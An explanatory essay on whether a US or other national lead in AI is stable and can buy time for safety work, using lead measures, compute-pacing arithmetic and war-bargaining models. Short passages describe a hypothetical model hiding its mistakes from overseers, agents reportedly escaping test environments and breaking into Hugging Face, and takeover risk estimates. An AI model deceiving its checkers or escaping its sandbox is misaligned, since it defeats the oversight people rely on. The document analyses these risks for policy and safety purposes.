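# Can one country's lead in AI be stable, and does it make AI safer?

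## What an AI lead is and what it would mean for one to be stable

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at any given time, called frontier models, come mostly from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their closest competitors are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The American and Chinese governments both see AI as a source of economic and military strength, and each wants its country to lead.

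A lead in AI also matters for safety. Nobody yet has a dependable method of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The work takes time, and a country with a close rival has less of it. Many people in the US government and the AI industry conclude that a clear American lead would make AI safer, because a country well ahead can slow down without losing its lead. Critics answer that rivals will act to end such a lead, that it will gradually disappear, or that the leader will use it to build still stronger AI. These arguments apply to whichever country is ahead.

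Part of the disagreement comes from the word "lead" itself, which people use for at least four different quantities.

### Four ways to measure a lead

The usual measure counts months. An evaluator gives the same tests to models from both countries, takes the trailing country's best model, and looks up when the leading country first had one that good. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used a version of this method on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It borrowed its statistics from school examinations. Each AI model has an ability θ, each test task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

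p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by the same factor. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds. CAISI estimated these abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks and drew a trend line through each country's best models. The lead in months is the distance between the lines along the time axis.

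The measured size of the US lead over China depends a good deal on the tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it was level with an American model released eight months earlier. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

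The gap in ability behind a lead of a given number of months also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Suppose the leader gains 50 points a month on some measure of ability and is 300 points ahead, which is a six-month lead. If progress doubles in speed on both sides, the same 300 points become a three-month lead, and a six-month lead becomes 600 points. Many developers expect AI progress to speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A lead that is short in time could then be a very large gap in what the models can do.

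In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, estimated the American lead at the AI frontier to be about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

CAISI's trend lines cover only publicly released models, and companies do not release everything they have. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the company gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. That model can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. A model like that can do research or break into networks for its owner whether or not the public can buy access. The gap between the best unreleased models is therefore closer to what a general or a laboratory director would want to know, but outsiders can only guess at it.

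The third measure is compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI models. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once and let a country run more copies of the AI it already has. Running more experiments brings diminishing returns, because research does not divide neatly into parallel pieces. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that three and a half times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed. The number of copies rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so nine times the chips can run roughly nine times as many AI workers. Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, therefore thinks that the American lead in compute, which he puts at several years, matters more than the American lead of a few months in research.

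The last measure is the use of AI in the economy and the armed forces. Anthropic lists model quality as one front of the competition, alongside adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience. It ranks model quality highest, but grants that a country could more than make up for slightly weaker AI by putting it to work faster and more widely. Anthropic has a stake in how people see this contest, since it sells frontier models and argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but this concession is more believable because it goes against the company's own emphasis on models. China's planners seem to be aiming at use. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described their goal as spreading AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services, rather than reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any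 intellectual work people can. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also treats applications as a separate level of the race, and the one China is most likely to dominate.

An invented example with two countries, Arden and Belmark, shows how far these measures can diverge. Belmark's best public model is as good as the one Arden released ten months ago. Arden's top laboratory has a private model four months ahead of anything it sells. Belmark's top laboratory has been more secretive, and its private model is only one month behind Arden's best public one.

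| Measure | Arden | Belmark | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model | Current | Ten months behind | Arden, by ten months |
| Best unreleased model | Four months ahead of its public models | One month behind Arden's public models | Arden, by five months |
| Compute | 5 million chips | 1 million chips | Arden, five to one |
| Use | 20% of factories and few army units | 60% of factories and most army units | Belmark |

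A minister in Arden could truthfully claim a ten-month lead, and a minister in Belmark could also truthfully claim to be ahead. Real measures of AI progress conflict in a similar way. On the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. MeriTalk reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that top American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The Stanford index also had the United States ahead on data centres and private investment, and China ahead on patents and industrial robots.

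### A lead is not yet a safety margin

A leader's safety margin is the part of its lead that it can use, and does use, to make AI safe without being overtaken. Suppose Arden is ten months ahead of Belmark and puts all of its effort into making its models more capable. A year later it is still ten months ahead, but it has reached every dangerous new capability just as soon as it would have with Belmark right behind it. Its safety margin is zero because it used none of its lead to make AI safe.

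How large could the margin be? Count speed in months of progress per calendar month, so that full speed is 1. Let the lead be L, let the leader slow to a pace s, and let the follower move at a pace f that is faster than s. The follower draws level after L / (f − s) months. In that time the leader has made only s months of progress per month, so caution has gained it

extra time = (1 − s) × L / (f − s)

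If the follower keeps to full speed, f is 1 and the formula gives L. A ten-month lead then gives Arden ten months of extra time, whether it stops completely or slows slightly for years. But f can change. If Arden drops to half speed, and Belmark, which had been progressing partly by copying Arden, slows to three quarters because there is less to copy, Arden gains twenty months. If Belmark instead takes advantage of the slowdown and speeds up to one and a quarter, Arden gains less than seven months.

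So the months in the headlines don't settle how cautious a country can be without losing its lead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters is how the gap would look if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply). Roughly, the larger the derived part, the more the follower slows when the leader does. But the channels that make a follower dependent also let it close the gap very fast, and a stolen model can cut the lead to nearly nothing in a day. Parrack calls a lead "functionally illusory" while rivals can do that.

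A leader with more compute than its rival can also be cautious without losing any months of its lead. It can use part of its chips to match the rival's research speed and the rest for safety and security work. This is one form of what Parrack and others call pacing, which means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed.

Even then, the extra time only gives a country the opportunity to make AI safer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and therefore has a commercial interest in how any slowdown works, thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that current models are different, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of lead time is more useful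 later than earlier, and a country that uses up its lead too soon may gain little from it.

### Equilibrium and stability

In game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change what they do. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain because any driver who switched sides alone would be worse off. An equilibrium can also be one that everyone dislikes. Two countries can both rush, even though each would prefer that both were careful, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

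People hope that the leading country will proceed carefully and the follower will accept second place. That situation is an equilibrium only if the follower would gain nothing from a sprint, theft or sabotage, and the leader would gain nothing by dropping its caution.

A state is stable in the dynamic sense if a system returns to it after a small disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable because it rolls back when nudged, whereas a marble balanced on top of a dome is also at rest but unstable, because the same nudge makes it roll off and not return.

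Leads can behave like either marble. Imagine that each year the follower copies away half of the gap, while the leader's greater resources add four months to it:

next year's gap = ½ × this year's gap + 4

A gap of eight months reproduces itself. If a theft suddenly cuts it to four, it recovers to six, then seven, then seven and a half, and the disturbance dies out. Now imagine instead that the leader's better AI helps to build its successor, so that the gap grows by half each year, while a determined effort by the follower takes off four months:

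next year's gap = 1½ × this year's gap − 4

An eight-month lead again stays at eight months, but any other lead moves further from eight. A nine-month lead grows to 9.5 months, then 10.25, then more than eleven, while a seven-month lead shrinks to 6.5, then 5.75, then less than five, and keeps shrinking. The numbers are made up, but this kind of compounding is a real possibility, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives it as one reason why the United States might reach very powerful AI well before anyone else. In this sense, a lead that keeps growing is just as unstable as one that collapses.

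In debates about AI, people use "unstable equilibrium" to mean two different things. Strictly, it describes a situation in which nobody wants to change course but a small disturbance would grow, as with a marble balanced on top of a dome. People also use it for situations in which somebody already has good reason to change course, which are not equilibria. The two problems need different remedies. Limiting a disturbance may require better security at the laboratories, while removing a rival's reason to act requires changing what the rival stands to gain.

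### Three ways a lead can fail

A follower can close the lead by building more chips, hiring better people, or copying or stealing the leader's models, and it may catch up before the leader has made use of the months it was ahead.

A rival can also attack the lead through preventive action, which means sabotage or a military strike meant to stop another country from becoming stronger in future. A government might be tempted to do this if it feared that the other country would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in an analysis done at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a version that adds duration, in which the holder gets its way across every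 form of power and can keep that position indefinitely. Both definitions require far more than being ahead. Whether AI could ever confer such an advantage is an open question, and Patell and Guest are doubtful, but a government that expected a rival to gain one might still strike first or take reckless risks with its own AI to catch up.

The underlying problem is the security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, its rivals become less safe and respond, and everyone ends up more exposed than before. This can happen even if nobody wants a war, because the rivals cannot be sure what the new strength is for. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended racing to artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Mateusz warns that carrying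 out this recommendation could start the race it was meant to answer. A programme can also cause alarm without being military. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

Finally, the leader can use its lead to build more capable AI. The gap between countries may then hold for years, with no theft or sabotage, and still provide no safety margin. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledges a version of this problem among companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that a leading company has more power to pull the others towards good practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for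 the sake of its mission. If so, a developer can use a lead for something other than capability, though Amodei is vouching for his own firm.

People disagree about which of these failures to expect. Supporters of a clear lead think it can last and gives the leading country time to slow down and make its systems safe. Those who doubt it can last expect rivals to copy, overtake or attack any country whose lead is large enough to frighten them. Others expect the leading country to use whatever time it has to build more powerful AI.

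## The case that a clear lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI-focused investment fund, brought this argument to a wide audience in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, in which they could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months. "Every month of lead will matter for safety," he wrote. He argued that a government only two months ahead at that point would have no margin and would rush through the explosion for fear that China would get there first. A government two years ahead could use part of its lead to hold progress back for six months while it checked its systems, or to move a large share of its compute from making AI more capable to aligning it.

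Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because whoever broke it could reach superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, before anyone else could respond. He saw a lead held by democracies as the main hope, but doubted that the United States was on course to keep one. He thought American laboratories' better algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger, and that Chinese spies could take that whole advantage unless security improved. He also thought China might build more data centres and power stations than the United States. That hasn't happened so far, since the United States has at least six times China's compute by recent estimates, but copying has turned out to be a real problem.

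Anthropic's May 2026 paper, *2028*, describes two versions of that year. In the one Anthropic wants, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. China cannot match American laboratories' 2028 achievements until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. In the other, Washington has done little, Chinese models are a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster. Anthropic warns that such a close race would pressure companies to release models without proper safety checks, and that governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

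Anthropic's commercial stake goes beyond chip controls. Penalties for distillation would also hold back its Chinese competitors, and government support for exporting American AI would widen its market. The argument could still be right, but the paper's evidence doesn't test it. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, against 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take less care than American ones, but the argument depends on whether either side becomes more careless as the gap narrows.

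The paper is also vague about what the United States would do with the lead. In its good scenario, the American lead is still growing and the extra time is used to work on rules and norms. Anthropic doesn't say in the paper that American developers would use the time to slow down. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar case for democracies acting together, which it thinks could set the pace in both the development and the security of powerful AI. But it does include some safety work, namely joint research on safeguards and common standards for reporting incidents.

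### What the leader does with the months

Take the invented countries Arden and Belmark again, and suppose that Arden is nine months ahead. The plan runs roughly like this:

1. Arden trains a model that can do most of an AI researcher's job. After a month of tests, its staff find that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking it.
2. Arden stops there. It trains nothing stronger and does not let the model design its successor.
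3. For five months researchers study the model itself. They reproduce the behaviour, look for its cause and try out remedies.
4. They spend two months retraining the model and testing whether the remedy holds in situations it has not met before.
5. In the ninth month Arden moves on, just before Belmark reaches the point where Arden stopped.

If Belmark were one month behind, Arden would have to choose between skipping the study and losing its lead.

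A lot has to go right for this to work. The tests have to catch the problem, and a model that hides its mistakes well might pass them. People have to be able to find a remedy within five months. Arden also has to know how far along Belmark is, which is difficult when Belmark keeps its best models private. Uncertainty about Belmark's progress reduces the time Arden has for safety work. If Arden's estimate could be wrong by three months in either direction, a careful Arden has to move on after six months instead of nine.

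Belmark then catches up, and its model may have the same flaw. Nothing in the plan so far makes Belmark stop to fix it. Aschenbrenner argues that the leader should use its position to enforce safety norms on everyone else. Parrack focuses more on defence, with the United States running several defending AIs for every attacking one that China could field. Both approaches require Arden to be stronger than Belmark after the pause, so Arden cannot use up its whole lead on the pause unless it has some other advantage, such as far more chips.

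The plan also treats Arden as a single developer, but real countries have several. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a version for companies. He prefers a global pause, but wants a fallback in case governments fail to agree on one. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would all pause together, for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't take it seriously. They would "burn the lead" by using that time for alignment research, and release their systems just before that company would overtake them.

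How long a developer can pause without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is of the nearest developer who will not stop, and that developer may be in the same country. Suppose Arden leads Belmark by nine months, but Arden's two top laboratories are a month apart and only the first is willing to pause. The first laboratory can then pause for only one month before the second catches up. Similarly, the 12 to 24 month lead over China that Anthropic describes would not reduce the pressure that American companies put on each other, unless they agreed to slow down together or the government made them.

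### Why supporters would save the lead for the end

Many supporters of a lead would rather the leader use it later than now, because they think a month of caution will be more useful just before very powerful AI arrives. *Slowing AI*, a short post on what its author calls "crunch time", collects the reasons. Safety researchers will have stronger AI to help them. They will also have a better idea of what the dangerous systems look like, which is Amodei's point about the 2023 calls for a pause. Governments will probably be more attentive. And a developer can do the extra work of making a particular system safe, known as the "alignment tax", only once that system exists. Using up a lead now would also leave the leaders less room to slow down later. The post gives the example of a temporary ban on the largest training runs, which would stop the leaders while everyone behind them caught up.

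The value of waiting is less certain than this makes it sound, because the same AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up the follower. Let G be the gap in ability, v the follower's speed in closing it, and a the factor by which AI multiplies the speed of safety research. If the leader stops completely, the amount of safety research it can do before the follower draws level, in months of ordinary work, is

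research gained = a × G / v

Suppose Arden is 300 points ahead and Belmark gains 50 points a month. If Arden stops now, Belmark catches up in six months. Later, when AI does much of the research, Belmark gains 200 points a month and closes the same gap in six weeks. But if AI has also made safety research four times as fast, Arden can do six months' worth of it in those six weeks, as much as it would have done by stopping earlier.

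Waiting is therefore better if AI helps the leader's safety researchers more than it helps the follower catch up, or if the later research is better targeted. Both seem plausible. The follower has weaker AI to help it, and researchers should learn more from studying a real system than from guessing about a future one. But some parts of the work hardly speed up. Legislators will not pass laws four times as fast because AI has improved, and a test that needs months of real use still needs months. For this kind of work, having six weeks late in development is much worse than having six months earlier on.

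One natural place to stop is just before AI systems become so clever that their developers couldn't control them if they turned out to be hostile. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a condensed account of a technical plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes going further when the lead is only months long. The plan accepts some risk of losing control earlier on to keep more time for the handoff, when developers let AI systems take over the work of making later systems safe.

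The plan relies on AI systems that may not be loyal to help find out whether AI systems are loyal. Alexander himself calls it dangerous but says it is hard to think of a better one if the race cannot be stopped. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan is in practice the same as openly trying to dominate AI, because under both, people who trust themselves should go as fast as they can. He has a point about the period before the pause, since until the last few months, a company that intends to use its lead to pause behaves just like one that doesn't.

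### How many months would be enough

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to describe what different amounts of lead time would make possible, and orders his plans by how much political will they need. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for concentrated safety work. In Plan C, the leading company has two to nine months and uses them to prepare a quick, possibly "janky" handoff of the work to AI systems. A company with four months can hardly expect to solve alignment in general, but it can try to establish that its current AI systems are trustworthy enough to continue the work.

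Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months would fall within Plan B. Dan Wang, a writer on China at the Hoover Institution, puts the present American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). That is enough for Plan C at best, and only if every company between the leader and its Chinese rivals also slows down.

Greenblatt also estimates the chance that AI takes over, from 7% under Plan A, in which international cooperation provides about ten years, to 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's judgements. They also don't measure how much each extra month reduces the risk, because the plans with more time also assume more willing governments and better-run companies.

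Larsen and Dean (2026) think that even a year's delay, twice the six months in Aschenbrenner's example, would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, with independent auditors checking, and then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which they would use to put a more lasting policy in place. How much time is enough depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody knows yet.

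### Spending chips instead of months

Parrack's proposal to use the American advantage in chips to allow more caution avoids part of this difficulty. Lennart Heim had already argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that compute was the real American advantage. Parrack asks what that advantage would make possible if the United States chose to slow down.

His estimate that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the research speed compares a leading American laboratory with a Chinese one whose AI is equally capable. The 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, so as a rough rule

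relative research speed = √(relative research compute)

Suppose for simplicity that the Chinese laboratory puts all its chips into making its models more capable. The American one can match its compute, and so its speed, with 1 ÷ 3.5 of its own chips, or about 29%. Other choices follow from the same rule:

| Share of American laboratory's compute spent on capability | Research speed, with the Chinese laboratory at 1 | Change in the lead over a year | Compute left for safety, security and customers |
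|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | Grows by about 11 months | None |
| 57% | 1.4 | Grows by about 5 months | 43% |
| 29% | 1.0 | None | 71% |
| 14% | 0.7 | Shrinks by about 3.5 months | 86% |

The 57% row covers another option Parrack mentions, in which the United States uses twice as much compute for research as China does and still lengthens its lead.

In practice, laboratories also have customers to serve. Larsen and Dean describe a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for customers. If both laboratories began with that division, the American one would need only about 18% of its total compute for capability research to keep up. Their example of a slowed-down company is similar, with 19% for capability research and 51% for customers. Other research, including safety work, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed chips would serve paying customers, which makes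 the proposal easier for companies to accept but less impressive as a safety programme.

Parrack also thinks slowing down might cause little or no delay in the end. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release then delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A laboratory that avoided such accidents might get just as far at a steadier pace.

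Estimates of the lead do not clearly support the research half of this argument. If American laboratories work 1.9 times as fast, their lead should grow by almost a year every year, yet estimates of the whole lead are still between six and nine months. Perhaps the advantage in chips is too recent to have had its full effect, or compute matters less for research than Parrack assumes. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories make up the difference by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models. If that is right, some of the compute that American companies use for research also helps their rivals. A leader also loses less of its lead by being cautious if its rivals copy it, because they slow down when it does, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026).

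### What could go wrong with the compute argument

Parrack himself considers three objections. One is that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies keep theirs apart. The ratio of 3.5 compares one American laboratory with one Chinese laboratory, so four such Chinese laboratories would have more compute together than the American one. Parrack responds by comparing national totals, and estimates that the United States has nine units of compute for every one of China's. If China spent half its compute on research, the United States could match that amount and have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much, for running AI in the economy and the armed forces.

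That is a good answer about the use of AI, but whether it holds for research depends on how American compute is divided among laboratories. Parrack writes that each leading American laboratory could match the Chinese effort with a small fraction of its chips. A laboratory with a fifth of American compute would need 28% of its chips, and one with a tenth would need 56%. The smaller laboratory would have much less to spare for safety, unless American companies also pooled their chips or the government lent it some.

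The next objection is that export controls might fail. If the leader has r times the follower's compute, the share it can spare while matching the follower's research is

spare share = 1 − 1 / r

At 3.5 to 1, the spare share is 71%. If China's laboratories doubled their compute while the American ones added none, it would fall to 43%, and at parity it would be zero. The national estimates differ, but the differences don't matter much here because all of them give a spare share between 84% and 90%. RAND's figures for 2025, 77% of the compute it counted for the United States and 12% for China, make a ratio of about 6.4. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven, Parrack at nine, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* at ten.

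How the ratio changes from here matters more. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that China would probably still need smuggled chips in 2027 and 2028. On these estimates, China's own factories will not close the gap soon, and it would close fastest if Washington sold more chips or stopped enforcing its rules. That could happen, since Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes American policy as torn between making deals with China and strict enforcement, and predicts something in between.

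Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Parrack's argument requires only a delay, so it is compatible with this conclusion if the dangerous period comes within the next few years. If alignment takes decades, the American advantage in chips will not last long enough.

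Finally, the United States might slow down too much and lose its lead. A reserve of chips offers some protection. Suppose a laboratory finds that it is three months behind and moves all its chips back into research, giving up its extra safety work. At 1.9 times its rival's speed, it gains 0.9 months every month and catches up in a little over three months. But the figure of 1.9 holds only when the two sides have equally good AI. If the rival had better AI that made its own research 1.9 times as fast, the laboratory would have no speed advantage. The laboratory would also have to notice in time that it was behind, and a Chinese developer that kept its best model secret could be well ahead before any American found out.

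## The case that rivals will not let a lead stand

In all of these plans, the leader slows down while its rival carries on with its own research. But the rival could also try to stop the leader. Several researchers think a government would do exactly that if it believed what supporters of a lead say about superintelligence. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI may give the country furthest ahead power over all the others, so the country behind expects to lose everything later, even if it is safe today.
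2. The leader cannot credibly promise restraint, because nobody could make it keep the promise once it had that power.
3. The rival therefore gains by sabotaging or attacking the leader's AI projects now, while it still can.
4. The leader expects this and hurries to finish first.

If all four steps hold, a lead is both unstable and bad for safety, because a leader in a hurry has no time to spare for safety, however many months ahead it is.

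### Why a rival might not wait

This argument draws on a theory of war that predates concern about AI. War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree about their relative strength should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fail to. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep the bargain later.

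The weakening side may then attack even if it is sure nobody plans to invade it, because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He thinks this fear made Germany's leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

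Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the risk of war depends on how large and how fast a shift in power is. A rising country cannot credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could then take by force. The most it can credibly offer its rival is everything today and, later, whatever it could not take by force. If its power is about to jump, that offer may not be enough to keep the rival from attacking first.

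Suppose Arden and Belmark dispute something worth 1 a period for ten periods. Arden is about to build AI that would let it take 0.9 a period by force, after subtracting its own costs of war. So from the second period on, Arden can credibly promise Belmark no more than 0.1 a period.

If Belmark fights now, it can expect 0.4 a period, less 0.15 in costs:

fighting now = 10 × (0.4 − 0.15) = 2.5

If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for is everything today and 0.1 in each of the nine later periods:

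peace = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

So Belmark fights, even though Arden has offered it everything there is to give today. If Arden could commit to leaving Belmark 0.35 in every period, Belmark would get 3.5 and Arden 6.5, and both would do better than in a war.

If Belmark's cost of fighting rises to 0.25 a period, fighting yields only 1.5, and Belmark accepts the 1.9 from peace. This assumes that Arden leaves it 0.1 in each later period. But in Fearon's version the stronger side takes all it can get, and the worse a war would be for Belmark, the less Arden needs to leave it. If Arden left it nothing, peace would be worth only 1 and Belmark would still fight.

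| Belmark's cost of fighting, per period | Total from fighting | Total from peace if Arden leaves it 0.1 later | Total from peace if Arden leaves it nothing later | Does Belmark fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Only if Arden would leave it nothing |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | No |

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, explains why a leader's promises might be unusually hard to trust. Countries that break treaties normally lose trade and allies. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to care about those losses, so its earlier treaties would not protect anyone. The post adds that a rival does not object to the technology itself. If the leader could somehow guarantee to share the benefits and leave other countries alone, waiting would be far more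 attractive than risking a nuclear war.

### What changes when both sides have nuclear weapons

The example suggests that countries with nuclear weapons should be much less willing to start a war, because the costs would be so high. Powell's model gives a simple condition for countries that care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, the other side attacks when

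Δ × (1 − d) > d

In this model, if war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, an increase of more than 25 percentage points in the leader's chance of winning is enough to make the rival attack. If war would destroy half or more, no increase is enough, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points. A full nuclear exchange would surely destroy that much, so the model predicts that the rival would not start a war it expected to become nuclear, even to stop the leader from gaining superintelligence.

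Nuclear weapons also make peace more attractive. As long as Belmark can destroy Arden's cities, Arden cannot take 0.9 a period by force, so it can credibly promise Belmark a larger share. The argument for a preventive attack therefore holds only if AI will overcome nuclear deterrence, or if the rival at least believes it will.

Fearon himself doubts the premise that would make his theory most frightening in this case. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even a country with a huge AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might therefore attack anyway. The newsletter Import AI takes a similar message from a RAND study by Burdette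 and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The newsletter answers "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI" to the question of whether the AI race makes war more likely.

A rival also has less damaging options than war. Suppose Belmark can sabotage Arden's project with an even chance of success. If the sabotage succeeds, the balance of power stays the same and Belmark gets 0.4 in each of the ten periods, or 4 in total. If it fails, Belmark gets 0.4 today and 0.1 in each later period, or 1.3 in total. The average is 2.65, which is 0.75 more than Belmark would get from the best peace available. Sabotage is worthwhile unless Belmark expects to lose more than 0.75 from retaliation.

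The theory therefore predicts that nuclear-armed rivals are much more likely to turn to sabotage, preferably of a kind that is hard to trace, than to open war. The danger is that one side misjudges how the other will respond. Governments are also likely to misjudge each other's AI, because satellite images can show how many data centres a country has but not which models are running inside.

### The Manhattan Trap

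Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this reasoning to argue that the assumptions that justify a US race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. They argue that racing makes sense only if superintelligence would bring military dominance and governments understand this. In that case, China also understands it and has a strong reason to stop the United States from getting there. They don't claim to know whether superintelligence would bring such dominance.

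They see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and think none of them helps:

- **China might not realise what superintelligence would mean.** But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no race to win.
- **The United States might hide its progress.** That would mean concealing enormous data centres, their power supply and the movements of well-known researchers. The original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union even in wartime.
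- **China might think it has a good chance of winning.** It would then have less reason to attack, but the race would have to be so close that neither side could spare anything for safety.

The last of these is the most damaging to the case for a lead. It implies that China would tolerate only a lead too small to make anyone safer, and would attack if the lead were large enough to allow a long pause.

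Katzke and Futerman are writing about a project that is about to give one country military dominance. A one-year lead in models that write software and analyse documents falls far short of that, and a rival might tolerate it for some time if it expected to catch up. The argument that rivals will not let a lead stand gets stronger as the leader approaches superintelligence, which is unfortunately also when supporters of a lead want the leader to use it.

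They also describe a dilemma about secrecy. If China can spy on an American project, it can copy the results and keep pace, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. The tighter security that Parrack and others want therefore has a drawback, because it removes a way for China to keep up without attacking.

They see dangers besides war. An AI could overpower other countries' armies only if it improved extremely fast, and developers are most likely to lose control of an AI when it is improving very fast. Whoever controlled such a system would also have as great an advantage over the rest of their own country as over China, which makes building it a questionable way to defend democracy.

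### Whether the leader would hurry

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear of a rival could lead a cautious government to take a risk it would otherwise refuse. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence now carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% chance of China building it first, which it regards as equally bad. It goes ahead because that is the smaller risk. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the term "suicide region" for this situation, in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

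A leader that expects an attack has more reason to hurry, because stopping for eight months to study its model gives its rival eight more months for sabotage. But speeding up makes the coming shift in power larger and more sudden, and Powell found that such shifts make an attack worthwhile. Hurrying helps only if the leader can finish before the rival reacts.

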